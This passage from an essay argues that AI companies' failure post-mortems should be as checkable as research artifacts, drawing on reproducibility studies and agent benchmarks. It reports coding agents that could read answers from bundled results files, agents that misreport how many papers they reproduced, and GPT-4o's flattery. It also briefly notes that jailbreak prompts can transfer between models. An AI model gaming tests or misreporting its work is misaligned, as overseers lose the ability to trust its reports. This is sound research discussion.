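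The Available badge is the weakest. OOPSLA, another programming conference, awards it without evaluating the artifact. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluation Guidelines* are stricter and ask for a tagged release, a labeled copy of the exact code that produced the paper. This addresses the problem of whether the released code matches the code that was run, which has troubled almost every attempt to check a deployed system.

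No badge requires reviewers to remove a component and see whether the result changes. A paper can therefore earn the Results Reproduced badge even if it is wrong about why its method works.

Reviewers also disagree about what the badges require. In Wu and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently reviewed 24 artifacts and chose the same final badge for only 54.2% of them. One disagreement was over whether the Functional badge required the full results or just a representative run. After clarifying the rules, they agreed on all 24 and agreed closely on 60 new artifacts, so unclear rules had caused much of the disagreement.

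### When people tried to run the code

In *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015) started with 601 papers. They tested only whether they could get the code and build it into a program that runs, not whether the program reproduced the paper's results. Among papers whose results relied on code, they succeeded within 30 minutes for 32.3%, and for 48.3% with extra effort. Including cases where they failed but the papers' authors assured them that the code would build raised the figure to 54.0%.

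Other researchers then rechecked the first round of results from Collberg's group. Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* lists 34 artifacts that the group had classed as not building but someone else was able to build, and only two confirmed failures. No one had rechecked another 63 reported failures, so the true error rate is unknown. Still, when an outsider can't get a company's code to run, the problem may be with the outsider's attempt rather than the code.

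For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff attempted to implement 255 machine-learning papers, published from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (64%). In ACM's current terms, these are replications. Raff avoided the code because it might differ from the paper. A step the paper forgot to mention would still run in the original program, but someone working from the paper alone would probably notice that something was missing.

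### Agents as reproducers and reviewers

AI agents have become very good at rerunning code that already works. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data from published studies, with no instructions beyond each study's README file. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, but others had already verified that the code for every task would run. The researchers also found 20 tasks in an earlier version of the test that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file that came with the code, which would have let an agent report the right number without reproducing anything.

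Agents do much worse on papers not selected for working code. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference and set in advance the result each agent had to obtain.

| What the authors released | Success rate of the best agent |
| --- | --- |
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

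Salunkhe and colleagues left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of the cost, and the strongest models would probably have scored higher. Scores also go out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the best score on one test of machine-learning engineering rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. But in *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several sciences and includes Anthropic's Fable 5.1, newer models still fully reproduced only 8.6% of papers, though they earned 49% of the available credit on average.

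The errors *RECLAIM* reports would be easy to make when investigating a failed chatbot. In 63 of 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of a method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. In 38, it measured the wrong released file. For seven papers, the released model card or settings file contradicted the paper, so even a careful agent had to choose which to believe. In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method but missed the target. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so the researchers couldn't separate agents' mistakes from chance, hardware differences or errors in the papers.

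Agents both overreported and underreported their successes. One model reported 43 reproductions, but the separate model that audited the logs confirmed 10. Another reported 19, and the auditor found 27.

Independent teams can also reach opposite conclusions. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 2026 event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference. They fully reproduced 266 papers and verified at least one claim in 51%. Teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. So when a single outsider confirms or refutes a company's explanation, that result needs checking too.

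Wu and colleagues tested agents as artifact reviewers. Their agent chose the same badge as human reviewers 70.56% of the time. It almost never awarded the Functional badge wrongly, but it missed about three in ten artifacts that deserved it. Many of the errors made by the agents they examined came after the code was running, when an agent had to decide whether the output supported a claim in the paper.

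### A leak that made models look accurate

The closest parallel to a failure investigation is research on data leakage. To test a predictive model, researchers normally train it on some of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. Leakage occurs when the model gets information during this process that it wouldn't have in real use, which makes it look more accurate than it is. For example, a model may appear to predict high blood pressure because its data include which patients already take drugs for it.

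Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They consider this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews they drew on examined the text of the papers but not the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan then did their own investigation of civil war forecasts. Several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They found 12 papers that tested such forecasts on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four had errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better.

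A 2019 paper by Wang reused a dataset whose missing values someone had already filled in, which can cause leakage. Suppose a country's income is missing for the year a war began, and the software estimates it from similar cases, counting the outbreak of war as a similarity. The estimate will then resemble the incomes of other countries at war. A flexible model can learn to recognize such estimates and "predict" the war from them, although nobody could have calculated them before the war started.

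Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error and ran the comparison again. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The correction reduced the complex models' lead over logistic regression from 0.14 to 0.01, or from about 14 more correctly ranked pairs in every 100 to about one more.

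This answers all four questions. The released material contained the faulty step, every run used that step's output, and correcting it removed almost all of the advantage. Rerunning Wang's code unchanged would presumably have given the original scores, so the paper could have received the Results Reproduced badge even though its main claim was wrong.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) add that nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers. A post-mortem without code has much the same problem. Even if it is honest and well written, the mistake may be in a step that nobody thought to describe.

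The study could find leakage only in papers whose authors had shared everything. Leakage may be just as common in papers without code, which could not be checked this way. Companies face the same incentive to share less, because critics can find more problems in a system when more of it is released.

### What a checkable post-mortem would publish

A paper's code can be kept as published, but a deployed service may change daily, and its operator seldom keeps a complete copy of each version. The inputs that made the service fail are often private conversations. Its output can also vary between identical requests, so a single rerun is weak evidence. To make a post-mortem checkable, a company would have to save versions before it knew which ones it would need.

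The table adapts the badges to post-mortems, using the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning as an example.

| Equivalent badge | What the company would publish | For the Claude Code bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | The faulty change, and identifiers and dates for every affected version | The lines that repeated the deletion, and the releases from March 26 to April 10 |
| Functional | Inputs that trigger the failure, the settings, and instructions for running them | A sample session, with a way to simulate an hour's absence |
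| Reusable | A switch for the fault, so that others can try their own inputs | A setting that turns the repeated deletion on and off |
| Results Reproduced | Ablation results, with the number of runs, and access to the same model for a rerun | Scores on a set of programming tasks with the bug on and off, and a fixed copy of Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's servers |
| Results Replicated | A description precise enough to rebuild the fault elsewhere | The deletion rule, which others could add to a different harness and model |

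A small number of runs can leave the size of an effect very uncertain. Suppose Claude Code completes 70 of 100 tasks without the bug and 55 of 100 with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28. With 1,000 tasks per version and the same success rates, the range would narrow to about 11 to 19. Nine of the 12 civil war papers gave no such measure of uncertainty when comparing models, and xAI gave none for its ablation of Grok's old instructions.

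By this standard, Anthropic's short program for the TPU compiler error might earn the Functional badge but not Results Reproduced, since it didn't regenerate any of the bad replies. OpenAI's command for removing the goblin line would earn Reusable for a claim about the line, but no badge for the claim about the training reward.

A company could also meet the standard and still mislead readers by releasing an artifact for only one of several faults. Outsiders would confirm that the fault was real and harmful, and might conclude that it explained every complaint. Publishing the failure rate after the fix and comparing it with the rate before the trouble began would guard against this.

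### Objections

The most serious objection to publishing triggering inputs is that attackers could reuse them. For an ordinary bug, the company can wait to publish until the fix is out, as people who find software vulnerabilities often do. Waiting helps less with a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, since the same prompt may work on other companies' models. The company could show such prompts to an outside evaluator and publish only the failure rates.

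To protect users' privacy, engineers could write a new conversation that fails on the faulty version and works on the corrected one, but this substitute can't show what caused the original failure. They could also ask the user for permission to use the original conversation and apply delta debugging to cut out everything that isn't needed to reproduce the failure, which would often include the personal details.

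Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold a training reward than a few lines of a harness, and the leak already let rivals read much of Claude Code's harness. Where the secret is valuable, embedded evaluators could run the tests privately, much as experts have reviewed source code under court orders. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer have to rely on the company alone to confirm its explanation.

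The time and expense of rerunning experiments are an old problem in artifact evaluation. On the cTuning site, the organizers of one computer architecture conference warn that some experiments, such as training a model, can take weeks or months to rerun, so not every artifact can earn the Results Reproduced badge. One remedy is to run the smallest experiment that still supports the claim, as Salunkhe and colleagues did. Their agents' attempts cost $12.21 each on average, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. Agents can also save reviewers time. In a small trial by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproducing papers with an agent's help took less than half as long as people working alone.

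Released code makes checking easier mostly for faults in prompts and harnesses. No outsider could test whether the new ratings signal caused GPT-4o's flattery, because only OpenAI could retrain the model without that signal.
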